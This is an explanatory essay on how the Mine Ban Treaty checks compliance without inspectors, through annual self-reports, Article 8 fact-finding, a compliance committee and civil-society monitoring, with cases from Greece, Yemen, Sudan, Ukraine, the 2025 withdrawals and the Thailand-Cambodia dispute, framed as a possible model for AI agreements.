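# The Mine Ban Treaty's self-reporting and fact-finding as a model for AI agreements that cannot be verified

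## How the Mine Ban Treaty checks its members without inspectors

The Mine Ban Treaty, also called the Ottawa Convention, bans the use, stockpiling, production and transfer of anti-personnel mines, which are designed to explode at the presence, proximity or contact of a person. It also provides for their destruction. Governments adopted it in 1997, and it entered into force on 1 March 1999. Twenty years later it had 164 parties, but the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan had not joined. The treaty has no inspectorate. Each party reports on itself once a year, and a party that suspects another of a breach can start a procedure that may end with a team of experts visiting that country.

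Whether states can trust an agreement that nobody inspects matters beyond mines. Jody Williams, who shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize with the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL), wrote the foreword to *The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention*, a 2019 paper from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). In it she describes the mine ban as a model for the campaign against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once someone activates them. Limits on such weapons, or on AI development, may be at least as hard to inspect as a ban on mines.

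A party to the treaty promises never to use, develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines, or to help anyone else do so. It must destroy its stockpile within four years of the date the treaty binds it, and clear the mined areas under its control within ten. The other parties can extend the clearance deadline by up to ten years at a time. A party may keep a small number of mines for training in detection and clearance. It must pass whatever laws it needs to prevent and punish violations on its territory.

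### The argument over inspectors in 1997

The negotiators had a recent model that used inspectors, the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997. Its standing organisation routinely inspects declared sites, and any party can demand a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a place it suspects. Hayashi (2006), in *The Ottawa Convention on Landmines in Two Perspectives*, notes that a party may demand one without first asking the suspected party to explain itself, and that especially grave cases go to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council.

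Austria, which wrote the drafts of the mine treaty, borrowed from this model. One early draft let any party request a challenge inspection anywhere on another's territory and gave a Board of Eminent Experts 24 hours to rule on the request. Accounts differ on when the clause appeared. Walkling (1997), in *111 States Consider Draft Treaty Banning Anti-Personnel Landmines*, placed it in the text that delegates discussed in Vienna in February 1997, and reported that it drew the strongest opposition there. The arms control researcher Trevor Findlay, in *Framework for a Mine-Free World* (1999), a journal issue from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), wrote that Austria added it after Vienna because many delegates found the draft too thin on verification. Walkling also wrote that no delegate at Vienna supported any verification regime, which is probably too strong. Maslen and Herby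 (1998), who both worked for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which took part in the talks, describe a split there in *An international ban on anti-personnel mines*, with some states pressing for procedures as thorough as those of earlier disarmament treaties.

Germany led the camp that wanted inspections. On 27 March its delegate told the Conference on Disarmament, the standing negotiating body in Geneva, that verification was "an essential aspect of any effective ban", and announced a meeting of experts solely on verification, to be held near Bonn on 24 and 25 April (*Final Record of the Seven Hundred and Sixty-Second Plenary Meeting*, 1997). Germany also drafted an "Option Paper for a possible Verification Scheme" to start the debate. A German proposal from the negotiations, which Hayashi cites, provided for on-site inspection at any party's request.

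Some 121 states attended the Bonn meeting, but the journalist Jo-Anne Velin was unimpressed. Velin (1997), *Verification Issue Cleaves Landmine Ban Supporters*, counts about 70 delegations that had been sent from nearby embassies to take notes. The meeting settled nothing, as Maresca (2009), *International Meeting of Experts*, also records. But in the summary, the chairman called for a practical and inexpensive approach, stressed the exchange of information, and raised the possibility of fact-finding missions, which is close to what the treaty adopted.

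The case for inspection was that a ban nobody can check may be worth little. Uruguay warned that the treaty could become a mere expression of good intentions, and the ICBL's 1996 draft included an annex on verification. Russia argued that no simple and inexpensive scheme could verify so complicated a ban, but it also wanted to move the whole subject to the Conference on Disarmament, where decisions need consensus. As Findlay notes, the states most doubtful about verification often preferred that forum, and campaigners suspected them of hoping the treaty would fail there.

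The practical argument against inspection was that mines are small, cheap and easy to make. Velin wrote that people could make them in a garage from innocuous parts. Canada, normally a champion of verification, argued that conventional inspection would not work unless governments were willing to spend millions of dollars on it, and that it was better to encourage compliance than to hunt for violations. Norway, Sweden and Switzerland feared that heavy verification would discourage states from joining. Mexico opposed verification on both legal and practical grounds, and many developing countries regarded it as a Western preoccupation left over from the Cold War. Governments were also already paying for two new inspection bodies, one for chemical weapons and one for nuclear tests.

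The ICRC wanted some independent way to investigate credible reports of mine use, but did not want to delay a clear prohibition to get it. It argued that states had very largely respected earlier humanitarian bans on particular weapons, even though those bans had no verification. History only partly supports this, since poison gas was used in the Iran-Iraq War despite the 1925 ban on its use.

Findlay gives what looks like the best explanation of why so many governments accepted a treaty without inspectors. States insist on strict verification when a cheat could gain a sudden and dangerous advantage, as with nuclear weapons or large numbers of tanks. Few of the negotiators feared that from mines, which they saw as defensive weapons. If a neighbour invaded and laid mines, the invasion would be a much greater threat than the mines. The negotiating governments were also largely self-selected.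 Those that thought mines vital to their defence, such as the United States in Korea or Finland on its Russian border, either failed to get the exceptions they wanted or only observed. So the parties accepted weak checks on a promise whose secret breach would do them relatively little harm as states, though it could still maim civilians.

The final conference, in Oslo in September 1997, produced the compromise. Velin's *Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process* (1997) reported that the worst fights over compliance were between supporters of the Mexican and the German positions. Canada took charge of the compliance article, which grew from seven paragraphs to twenty. Much of the new text protected the sovereignty and commercial secrets of the state under suspicion. The wording had also softened during the negotiations. "Verification of compliance" became "facilitation and clarification of compliance",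 an on-site inspection became a fact-finding mission, and the inspected state became the "requested" state. The parties, instead of a board of experts, would now decide whether to send a mission.

### What a party must report each year

Most routine checking relies on the reports required by Article 7. Each party must submit its first report within 180 days of the treaty's entry into force for that party, and an update covering the previous calendar year by 30 April every year after that. The reports go to the UN Secretary-General, who passes them to all the other parties. They cover nine subjects, some of which are much easier than others for people outside the government to check.

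| What the party must report | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|
| Laws and other national measures against banned activities | Nearly everything, where statutes are public |
| All stockpiled mines, by type, quantity and, if possible, lot number | The declared mines, if the party admits observers. Nobody can confirm that the list is complete |
| Location of known or suspected mined areas, with types, quantities and dates of laying as far as possible | A good deal, from surveys, clearance work and casualties, except where fighting or the army closes the area |
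| Mines kept or transferred for training, mines transferred for destruction, and the institutions authorised to hold or transfer them | Little. The numbers rest mainly on the party's word |
| Progress in converting or closing mine factories | Known factories, with access. Hidden workshops escape notice |
| Destruction programmes: methods, sites, safety and environmental standards | The sites and methods, with access |
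| Types and quantities of mines destroyed | Whatever observers watch or document |
| Technical features of mines produced or held, including photographs | Much of it, since deminers can compare the details with mines they dig up |
| Warnings given to people near mined areas | Most of it, by asking the people who live there |

An observer can count mines and watch engineers blow them up, but Findlay argues that nobody can ever show conclusively that a country has none left. Production is hardly easier to check. A mine factory needs no unusual building and gives off no telltale emissions, so satellites are unlikely to find one, and an inspector would have to know where to look before the owners emptied the plant. The report has no separate heading for use, so a party that laid new mines would have to disclose them under mined areas, with the date. Few governments will volunteer that information.

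Mines kept for training are another weakness. The treaty allows "the minimum number absolutely necessary". Several governments said in 1997 that one or two thousand would be enough. By 1999 Japan intended to keep 15,000 and Spain 10,000, according to Stephen Goose and Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, writing in the same UNIDIR issue. Because the treaty sets no number, it is difficult to call either figure a breach. Findlay compared this gap to the exception for scientific whaling.

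No official body audits the reports. The parties judge each other's honesty themselves, and some report late or never. Velin got the impression in Oslo that the negotiators had written such detailed requirements mostly to keep governments talking and to build a record for measuring progress. Even an unaudited report has some value for this, because it commits a government to a figure that someone may later contradict.

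### From a question to a fact-finding mission

When parties doubt another member's compliance, they turn to Article 8. It first requires them to consult and cooperate, which can be enough to settle many concerns. The formal procedure begins when one or more parties send another a Request for Clarification about its compliance through the UN Secretary-General, with all appropriate information. The receiving state has 28 days to reply, also through the Secretary-General. Parties must refrain from making unfounded requests.

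If the requesting state receives no reply, or an unsatisfactory one, it may take the matter to the next regular Meeting of the States Parties. In the meantime, either state may ask the Secretary-General to use his or her good offices, meaning quiet mediation. A state unwilling to wait may propose a special meeting. The Secretary-General then polls all the parties and, if at least one third agree within 14 days, must convene the meeting within another 14 days. With 164 parties, calling the meeting requires the support of 55 states, and a quorum of more than half requires 83.

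The meeting first decides whether to consider the matter further. It must try for consensus, but a majority of those present and voting is enough. If the meeting needs more clarification, it authorises a fact-finding mission and sets its mandate, also by majority. The accused state has no veto, but it can invite a mission at any time without a vote.

A mission has up to nine experts. The Secretary-General keeps a list of experts nominated by parties, and appoints the team after consulting the requested state. Nationals of states that requested the mission or are directly affected by it cannot serve. A party can also bar a listed expert from missions on its own territory by objecting in writing before the expert is appointed.

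The team must give at least 72 hours' notice and then arrive as early as it can. (Findlay compared this favourably with the 120 hours allowed for chemical weapons inspections, but the comparison does not hold because Findlay read the 72-hour minimum as an upper limit.) The experts may bring equipment, and the host must make all efforts to let them speak to anyone who may have relevant information. Findlay knew of no earlier arms control agreement with such a provision.

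The host must also give the mission access to all areas and installations under its control where relevant facts might be found. It may restrict access to protect sensitive equipment, information or areas, to follow constitutional rules on property and searches, or to keep the experts safe. If it does, it must make every reasonable effort to show its compliance by other means. The mission may stay up to 14 days in the country and up to 7 at any one site, unless the two sides agree to a longer stay.

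The experts report to the meeting through the Secretary-General. The parties may then ask the state to correct the problem within a set period, and it must report back on what it has done. They may also suggest other ways to resolve the matter, including legal procedures outside the treaty. If the cause is beyond the state's control, they can instead recommend measures such as help with clearance. If the parties can't reach consensus, these decisions need two thirds of those voting, which is a larger majority than sending a mission requires.

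Hayashi observes that the treaty provides no response when a state ignores the parties' suggestions, and has no counterpart to the Chemical Weapons Convention's clause on taking grave cases to the Security Council. The procedure is also slow. A state that uses its full 28 days and then waits out both 14-day periods has eight weeks before a special meeting opens, and the meeting has no deadline for its decision. That is long enough to move a stockpile or empty a workshop. The delay is less useful to a state that has laid mines along a contested border, because a minefield is harder to remove than a stockpile and its victims remain as witnesses.

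The written provisions are still fairly strong. Findlay judged them "not too far" from the best practice of the time, and noted that inspections under the nuclear test ban need 30 votes out of 51 on its executive council. The greater problem may be political, because any mission under the mine treaty would be exceptional, while one more visit causes little offense where inspectors come routinely. Findlay expected even a reasonable request to look inflammatory. Governments seem to have agreed, since they left the formal steps unused until 2025 and, as ICBL's *Ensuring Compliance* recounts, dealt with allegations through improvised consultations.

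### A committee to ask and a campaign to look

In 2014 the parties set up a permanent body for those consultations, the Committee on Cooperative Compliance. Its five members are all governments. In 2025 they were Japan, which held the chair, Belgium, Cambodia, Germany and Peru. The committee's *Preliminary Observations* (2025) set out its mandate, which is to consider, "objectively and informally", whether a concern about banned activity is potentially credible. If it is, the members try to clarify it in close consultation with the state involved, suggest steps, and bring their conclusions to the full meeting of the parties. They also press governments to file their reports and pass the necessary laws.

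The committee works by writing to governments and talking with them. In March 2025 it reminded all 164 parties of the April deadline, ran an online workshop on reporting, and asked 43 parties what they were doing about national legislation. When mine use is alleged, the committee asks the government concerned what it has done to investigate, meets its ambassador in Geneva, and publishes a summary of the answers. The advantage over Article 8 is that no state has to accuse another in public, and the accused state can talk without first losing face.

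But the committee has no investigators, so it can learn about a case only as far as the government cooperates. Since December 2014 it has been in dialogue with Sudan over allegations that the army used mines. An investigation board under Sudan's own mine action centre found that the army had laid none in the places the board could examine. The board could not reach three other places because of the security situation, and in November 2023 Sudan reported no further progress. In its 2025 observations the committee thanked Sudan for its engagement and looked forward to more, which was probably all it could do with the means it has.

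Much of the independent evidence comes from the Landmine Monitor, which the ICBL created in 1998. Its founders wanted to check governments' Article 7 reports without relying on those governments. Williams calls the ICBL the first civil society group to monitor a treaty in practice. According to Goose and Wareham, the system began with a network of researchers, a central database and an annual report timed for the parties' yearly meeting. Five organisations ran it, including Human Rights Watch, Handicap International and Norwegian People's Aid. For the first report, in 1999, more than eighty researchers, including campaigners, journalists and academics, gathered information on over 100 countries. Most worked in the country they wrote about.

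That method detects some breaches better than others. Local researchers can talk to survivors, deminers and soldiers, so they tend to learn of mine use. The first report named Angola, Guinea-Bissau and Senegal as having used mines after signing the treaty, although Senegal denied it. The researchers found no evidence that signatories had exported or imported mines, but Goose and Wareham noted that this did not prove that none had, because such shipments are hard to trace. Secret stockpiles are also hard to detect, because researchers without a right of entry cannot look inside army depots.

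Some scholars think this kind of public exposure is the treaty's real means of enforcement. Hayashi cites Ramesh Thakur and William Maley, who argued in 1999 that states obey humanitarian law mainly because they fear disapproval, and that the treaty needed stronger watchdogs more than stronger inspections. Hayashi accepts that stigma is powerful but sees no reason to do without verification, since each can support the other. The way campaigners and the committee have come to share the work supports this view to some extent. In January 2023 Human Rights Watch published evidence that Ukrainian forces had used mines around the city of Izium, and within four weeks the committee had written to Ukraine for an explanation. But only a party to the treaty can file a Request for Clarification, so however good the campaigners' evidence is, the formal procedure does not begin until a government is willing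 to make the accusation in its own name.

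## Overdue stockpiles, missing reports and alleged mine use

Most parties have done what they promised. By late 2025, 94 had finished destroying their stockpiles, more than 55 million mines in all, according to ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025). (The ICBL became the ICBL-CMC when it merged with the Cluster Munition Coalition.) Only Greece and Ukraine still held stockpiles past their deadlines. Norwegian People's Aid (2025) counted 31 parties that had become mine-free, and Croatia followed early in 2026.

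Human Rights Watch judged in its *Statement on compliance to the Mine Ban Treaty intersessional meeting* (2025) that compliance with the core provisions "has generally been impressive". It gave much of the credit to cooperative compliance, the practice of handling suspected breaches through reports, dialogue and practical help. Its contribution is hard to establish because most governments that joined had already decided they could do without mines, and they might have kept their word under almost any procedure. The 55 million figure also counts only declared mines, so it would omit any stock that a government never declared.

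The parties have cleared mined land more slowly than they have destroyed stockpiles. In 2014 they set a goal of clearing all of it by 2025. Of the 32 parties that still had clearance deadlines in late 2025, 26 had been clearing land for twenty years or more. Few of them are in breach, because they can obtain extensions, and 14 governments asked for one in 2025. Sometimes a request is enough to end a breach. In 2023 campaigners congratulated Eritrea on returning to formal compliance when it asked for more time. The treaty allows no extensions for destroying stockpiles, so Greece and Ukraine are in violation while countries with far more dangerous minefields are not.

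Reporting is patchy. In 2025 the treaty had 166 parties, and UNODA (2025) listed 114 that still had duties to fulfil. Three others had yet to file the first report that would establish which duties applied to them. Mine Action Review's *SRAAP Results of 2025 monitoring relating to survey and clearance* (2025) shows that at least eight parties with mined land had not filed their annual reports six months after the April deadline: Cameroon, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Eritrea, Ethiopia, Niger, Nigeria, South Sudan and Ukraine. Several of these countries are poor or at war, so a missing report may reflect weak administration as easily as an attempt to hide something. Filing a report is also weak evidence of compliance, since Sudan and Yemen had filed theirs even though both countries' armed forces have been accused of laying mines.

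Some reports have become more informative. Nineteen parties broke down their 2024 figures for risk education (teaching people how to avoid mines) by age and sex, compared with eight in 2019. But the numbers of mines kept for training are still as hard to judge as in the 1990s. ICBL-CMC found that 62 parties keep mines for this purpose and 23 of them keep more than a thousand. Bangladesh and Finland each had more than 12,000.

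The remaining failures are of four kinds, and inspectors would have helped with only some of them. A government may meet its obligations late and admit it, break the ban in secret, announce that the ban no longer applies to it, or leave the treaty lawfully.

### Greece destroys its mines late

Greece should have destroyed its stockpile by 1 March 2008. It reported the mines it still held and did not dispute that it was late, so nobody had to uncover the failure. The other parties asked for progress reports. At their meeting in December 2025, they again recorded that Greece was in non-compliance. The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Intersessional meetings* (2026), the programme for June 2026, set aside time for Greece to explain what it had done since.

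Greece began sending mines to Croatia for destruction in 2024. ICBL-CMC reported that the process paused in 2025. But Transcend's *Global Mine Ban Treaty Meeting Ends with Withdrawals by Five States* reports that Greece told the December meeting it had destroyed over 81,000 mines in the previous five months and transferred more than 260,000 to Croatia, with further work planned for 2026 and 2027. The pause was probably temporary, since Human Rights Watch also welcomed "significant progress" on the 2025 transfers when it addressed the parties in 2026.

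Nobody disputed how many mines Greece had, so having inspectors count them would have added little. Greece lacked a finished arrangement for destroying them, and perhaps enough reason to hurry. The cooperative approach had some value because it kept the government answering questions for about seventeen years. Greece did eventually ship the mines, but it is less clear whether the questions brought that about. A penalty for each year of delay might have worked faster, but the treaty provides none.

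### Yemen and Sudan investigate themselves

Between mid-2024 and October 2025, armed groups used mines in ten member countries, and Russia laid them extensively in Ukraine, which is also a member. The treaty binds only member governments, and only a few of these have faced accusations that their own forces used mines.

Yemen is the clearest case of a party that broke the ban in secret and later admitted it. In 2011, during the uprising against President Ali Abdullah Saleh, Republican Guard troops laid mines at Bani Jarmooz, near the capital, Sanaa. Journalists and Human Rights Watch documented the minefields in 2013. That November the prime minister's office acknowledged a "violation" of the treaty. The admission was probably easier because Saleh had left office by then, and the new government was admitting to what its predecessor's troops had done.

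After Yemen's admission, the other parties wanted to know who was responsible and what Yemen would do about it. More than a decade later, they were still waiting for a full answer. In December 2025, the campaigners at ICBL-CMC thanked Yemen for yet another update on its investigation (*Statement on Compliance*, 2025). Civil war has divided the country for most of that time, so the delay does not necessarily mean bad faith.

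Inspectors on the spot could have caught the breach sooner, because the mines stayed where the soldiers had put them. But they would have needed a reason to visit that particular place and safe passage through a country in revolt. An outside team might have been more useful after the admission, when everyone knew about the mines but not who had ordered them laid. A journalist has no right to make an officer answer that question, and a government may not want to ask it.

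Sudan has made no such admission. Its own inquiry cleared the army but did not reach three of the places in question. The government has kept talking to the other parties. It repeated its commitment to the treaty at their meeting in June 2025 and gave another update in December.

This is a weak basis for acquittal. The investigators worked under the national mine action centre, which is part of the same state as the army, and the other parties have never sent a mission to test their findings. Still, an international team could not have entered those three places any more than the Sudanese team could, because the fighting closed them to everybody. It could have reported more credibly on the places that were open, and might have been franker about how little anyone could conclude about the others.

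None of the four main compliance cases involves a hidden stockpile. This may be because parties have hidden few mines, or only because nobody has found them. The treaty's good record is least informative about hidden stockpiles, where regular inspection of army depots would be most valuable.

### Ukraine's stockpile and the evidence of use

Ukraine missed its 1 June 2010 deadline for destroying its stockpile nearly four years before Russia first seized Ukrainian territory, so the fighting can explain only the later part of the delay. For years the Ukrainian government, much like the Greek one, did not hide that it was late.

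The full-scale invasion of February 2022 raised concern that Ukraine might use its leftover mines. Human Rights Watch accused Ukrainian forces of using PFM mines, small plastic devices that rockets scatter over a wide area, around Izium that year while Russia occupied the city. Ukraine did not admit using them but publicly promised to investigate.

The promise has produced nothing that the other parties can examine. In November 2023, Steve Goose complained in Human Rights Watch's *Statement on Compliance to the Mine Ban Treaty Twenty-First Meeting* (2023) that six months had passed without details or results. Campaigners were still waiting for an update in 2026.

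Meanwhile, evidence of newer breaches grew. In November and December 2024 the United States announced two transfers of anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, apparently reversing an export moratorium it had kept since 1992. As a non-member, the United States was free to send the mines, but Ukraine had promised under the treaty never to acquire any. Ukraine's government still appeared to welcome the transfers, according to Human Rights Watch, and news reports in early 2025 showed Ukrainian soldiers handling the mines.

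ICBL-CMC drew on Ukrainian social media accounts which suggested that companies and individuals were also producing mines in Ukraine. Some of the newly used devices seem to have come from drones, according to Global Issues' *Landmine casualties hit four-year high as treaty setbacks deepen* (2025). In 2025 the Landmine Monitor reported only "increasing indications" of Ukrainian use, on an unclear scale. Its 2026 edition, published on 24 November, found that Ukraine had been using mines, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026).

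Much of this became known without inspectors. Washington announced the transfers itself, and Ukrainian military units posted some of the other evidence online. An inspection team could have established the scale of the use, where the mines came from and who authorised them. It could have done this fairly safely in workshops and depots behind the lines, but could have done very little on the front, where soldiers lay most mines.

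The overdue stockpile adds to the uncertainty because Ukraine did not file its latest Article 7 report, so the other parties have no current figure for the mines it still holds. Human Rights Watch has asked the government to account for the mines and secure them so that they do not reach the battlefield. Without a report, outsiders can't tell whether mines that were overdue for destruction in 2010 are now supplying the war.

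### Ukraine tries to suspend the treaty

On 18 July 2025 Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty's operation for the duration of the war. Its foreign ministry pointed out that Russia, which never joined, had used mines extensively since 2014 and on a massive scale since 2022. The ministry said this gave "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor" (Global Rift, *The Ottawa Treaty at 29*, 2026). Ukraine's legal argument is that a state may suspend certain treaty obligations while fighting an international armed conflict.

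The military argument is serious. The treaty's negotiators in 1997 saw little danger in a neighbour's secret mines. But Ukraine faces an invader that never joined the treaty and lays mines openly, so the treaty binds only the side under attack. Better verification would not change that, because inspectors have no authority in a country that has not joined.

Ukraine seems to have chosen suspension over withdrawal because withdrawing would not have freed it to use mines in this war. Under Article 20, a withdrawal normally takes effect six months after a state gives notice, but a state that is engaged in an armed conflict when the six months end remains bound until the conflict is over.

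That clause is also the best legal argument against the suspension. The drafters decided that a member at war must wait before it can give up its obligations. If a government could suspend the treaty instead, the clause would have no effect. The treaty also bans mines "under any circumstances", and a ban on a weapon has little point if it lapses in wartime.

Critics also argue on humanitarian grounds that, because most of the fighting is on Ukrainian soil, any mines Ukraine lays there will endanger its own people when they return. About 132,000 square kilometres of the country, nearly a quarter of its territory, may already contain mines or other unexploded munitions. A Ukrainian commander might answer that losing the land to Russia would be worse for the same people. All the treaty's members settled that question in advance by joining, and Ukraine is in effect asking to reopen it.

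Several parties, including Norway, Belgium, Austria, Switzerland, New Zealand and Colombia, sent the UN Secretary-General formal objections to Ukraine's suspension of the treaty, according to Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm*. At their meeting in December 2025, the parties rejected the suspension and reaffirmed that the treaty applies at all times, including during war. Ukraine did not attend, and the parties invited it to continue a cooperative dialogue.

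This answer was firm on the law but carried no penalty. ICBL-CMC had already described the public reaction of other parties to the treaty's recent troubles as "relatively muted". Many of them support Ukraine against Russia and may not want to punish it for how it defends itself. They have some leverage through funding. Ukraine received $252.4 million for mine action in 2024, a third of the international total, although part of this came from the United States, which is not a party to the treaty. But cutting that funding would leave more mines in the ground, which would work against the treaty's purpose.

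The rejection has changed little so far. Ukraine's annual report was still missing in June 2026, and that November the Landmine Monitor published its finding of mine use. Ukraine publicly claims to have suspended the treaty, but the numbers of mines it has received, made and laid remain unknown. Inspectors would not have been needed to discover the claimed suspension, because Ukraine announced it. They might have supplied the missing numbers, but only with the consent of a government that no longer submits even its own annual report.

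### Five governments leave lawfully

Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland withdrew under Article 20, which gives every party the right to leave the treaty. A withdrawing party must notify all the other parties, the UN Secretary-General and the Security Council, and fully explain its reasons. The other parties can object but cannot block the withdrawal.

| Country | Gave notice | Ceased to be a party |
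|---|---|---|
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

These were the first withdrawals in the treaty's history. Lebanon joined at around the same time. *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026), an announcement from the British-based demining charity Mines Advisory Group (MAG), gives the resulting total as 162 parties.

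All five countries border Russia, and all gave much the same reason, the worsening security of their region. According to Counter-IED Report's *Clearing the Mines 2025 report reveals worst ever violations*, Finland's government said that it had assessed its defence needs after Russia's war on Ukraine profoundly changed its surroundings, and that it remained committed to the treaty's humanitarian aims. Finland had doubted the ban from the start and did not join until 2012.

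Campaigners fear that the departures will weaken the stigma that has kept even some non-members from using mines. Norwegian People's Aid called the conduct of a few parties disappointing but said it did not diminish what the treaty had achieved. Both may be right. The departing countries destroyed their stockpiles and will have to buy or make mines if they want large numbers again. But the next government that feels threatened will find it easier to leave now that five have done so.

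The five announced their withdrawal, explained why, and waited out the six months, so there was no cheating for an inspector to find. For a treaty that depends on its members' candour, this is a much better way to fail than a secret breach, because neighbours and allies had time to adjust. Stronger verification probably would not have kept the five inside either, since they were worried about Russia, and no inspection of the treaty's members could have reassured them about a state outside it.

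The wartime rule in Article 20 may even have encouraged them to leave. The rule protects civilians when they most need it by keeping a country bound by the ban once war has begun. But a government that expects an attack, and thinks it may then want mines, has to leave while it is still at peace.

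## Thailand and Cambodia: the first formal request under Article 8

Thai soldiers on patrol near the Cambodian border set off a mine on 16 July 2025 and another on 23 July. Thailand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Thailand's Response under the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2025), said both explosions happened on established patrol routes inside Thailand, in Ubon Ratchathani province. They injured several soldiers and left two permanently disabled. The ministry concluded that someone had recently laid the mines in ground that deminers had already cleared, and it accused Cambodia of breaking the treaty. Cambodia, a party since 2000, denied the accusation.

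On 23 July, the day of the second explosion, Thailand wrote to the Japanese ambassador who was to preside over the parties' December meeting and accused Cambodia of violating the treaty. On 24 July it wrote to her again and sent the UN Secretary-General a Request for Clarification.

The Delegation of Thailand (2025) later told the other parties that nobody had used Article 8 before. This appears to be true of the article's formal steps, since it fits the ICBL's independent account of how governments handled earlier cases. But governments had already consulted each other informally, which Article 8 also covers.

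### From the first letter to the December meeting

The Secretary-General replied on 31 July that he was ready to pass the request on to Cambodia, and invited Thailand to send more information. Thailand sent a letter with a file of evidence on 22 August (Permanent Mission of Thailand to the United Nations, 2025). Two more explosions had occurred on 9 and 12 August, days after the two governments agreed a ceasefire in Kuala Lumpur. Thailand asked Cambodia to explain those as well.

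Cambodia answered, but Thailand was not satisfied. On 1 December, the day the treaty parties' annual meeting opened in Geneva, Thailand sent the Secretary-General a complaint about the replies, further evidence, and questions about two newer incidents. One of these incidents happened two weeks after the two governments signed a joint declaration in Kuala Lumpur.

Thailand seems to have been undecided about how far to push. On 4 December the Delegation of Thailand told the meeting that it remained committed to settling the matter through its existing channels with Cambodia. The next day the foreign minister asked for a fact-finding mission. In *Statement by H.E. Mr. Sihasak Phuangketkeow, Minister of Foreign Affairs of Thailand*, Phuangketkeow (2025) said that seven Thai soldiers had lost their legs in recent months, and asked what would follow the next casualty if a party could lay mines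 and simply deny it.

Thailand addressed the request to the Secretary-General's good offices. This was an odd route, because the Secretary-General can mediate, but a fact-finding mission needs either a vote of the parties or an invitation from the accused state. Thailand may have hoped that mediation would lead to an invitation, so that it could avoid a vote it might lose.

The parties made no decision on the request. The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Final report* (2025) records that they "took note" of the committee's contacts with Thailand and Cambodia, of a UN briefing on the Secretary-General's role, and of what each country had said. According to the Convention's official summary, only those two governments spoke under the agenda item on Article 8, and each then replied to the other twice.

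Later that month the two armies fought again, as they had in July. On 27 December, at a border checkpoint, the two countries adopted a joint statement reaffirming a ceasefire, according to *Cambodia, Thailand Adopt Joint Statement, Reaffirm Commitment to Ceasefire* (2025) from AKP, the Cambodian state news agency. Observers from ASEAN, the Southeast Asian association to which both countries belong, attended.

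| Formal step | What the treaty provides | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Request for Clarification | One party sends it through the Secretary-General, with all appropriate information | Thailand sent it on 24 July 2025 and the supporting file on 22 August |
| Reply | Within 28 days | Cambodia had replied by 1 December, when Thailand complained about the answers |
| Special meeting | Within 28 days of the proposal, if a third of the parties agree | None took place |
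| Regular meeting | May take up the matter at its next session | The parties took note of it in the week of 1 December |
| Good offices | Either state may ask for them before a meeting | Thailand asked on 5 December, for help in setting up a mission |
| Fact-finding mission | By majority vote, or at the accused state's invitation | The 2025 meeting recorded no vote, and Cambodia issued no invitation |

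### How old the mines are, and who laid them

Thailand's case starts with the mines, which it identified as PMN-2s, a Soviet-designed plastic type that explodes underfoot. It said their condition and location showed that someone had laid them recently. Such evidence can be good, because a mine that has spent thirty years in the soil usually has a stained casing and roots grown around it. But plastic doesn't rust, and a mine taken from a depot will look new when it is dug up, whatever its date of manufacture. The mine that injured someone is also in pieces, so investigators learn most from unexploded mines nearby, and only if nobody has moved them first.

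Cambodia replies that these are old mines in a former war zone. Its *Request for an extension of the deadline* (2025) for mine clearance traces the country's contamination to conflicts that lasted from the early 1960s to the end of 1998 and left most of the mines in the northwest. Thailand's own figures partly support this account. Thailand says it has released more than 99 per cent of its contaminated land and that the rest lies along the Cambodian border.

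Old contamination is a weaker explanation for mines in ground that deminers had already cleared, though deminers do miss some. Several explosions within months on regular patrol routes are also harder to attribute to old mines than a single accident. But soldiers move around more when a border is tense, and they may step on ground that nobody has walked on for years.

Even if the mines were new, someone would have to show who laid them. Thailand says that the Cambodian army has PMN-2s. It also says that it destroyed its own stockpile in 2003 and its last training mines in 2019, which would rule out a Thai source, but no official body audits such figures. The type of mine reduces the number of suspects but doesn't prove who laid it, because anyone who digs up an old PMN-2 can lay it again. Lot numbers that matched mines in a Cambodian depot would be better evidence, but an investigator would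 need access to the depot to check.

Phuangketkeow also cited video that he said shows Cambodian personnel training to deploy PMN-2s. If the video is authentic, it is damaging, because the treaty lets parties keep mines only for training in detection and clearance. But it would not connect the people shown to the mines that injured the Thai patrols.

The ASEAN observers come closest to being neutral witnesses. Phuangketkeow said they confirmed that the mines were freshly laid, but he did not say they had identified who laid them. The claim that Cambodia did so is Thailand's own. Cambodia objects that Thailand chose which places and objects the outside observers could examine. In February 2026, its mine action authority said that findings Thailand had reached alone could not be definitive and asked for joint technical verification, according to *Cambodia Reaffirms Ottawa Convention Commitments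 Amid Reports of Anti-Personnel Mines Along Border* (Nika, 2026).

The complaint is partly fair, because a government that says its soldiers are the victims should not be the only one to collect the evidence. But the same complaint would apply to almost any mine that exploded on Thai-held ground, and Thailand could hardly have left the area untouched while its patrols were still using it. No impartial body has published a finding on who laid the mines.

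### Why the procedure was slow

Sending everything through the Secretary-General accounted for only part of the delay. He took a week to answer the first letter. Thailand then spent three weeks assembling the evidence he had invited, probably because it had filed so soon after the second explosion. Later explosions led to new questions, the last of them on the opening day of the December meeting. Governments that wanted to wait could reasonably say that Cambodia hadn't yet had its 28 days to answer those questions.

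The treaty has a faster route, which Thailand does not appear to have tried. If the process had started on 24 July and every deadline had run in full, a special meeting could have opened by about 18 September. If it had started with the August evidence, the date would have been about 17 October. Both dates were well before the regular meeting and before the December fighting. But Thailand would have needed about 55 governments to support it, and it may have doubted that they would.

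The need for a vote was probably the greatest obstacle. The meeting has to try for consensus before it votes, and Cambodia, which was present, could have blocked it. Voting for a mission would also have looked like taking Thailand's side in a border dispute that had already led to fighting. No third state spoke under the Article 8 item, which is consistent with this explanation, but governments don't have to explain their silence, so it is partly a guess.

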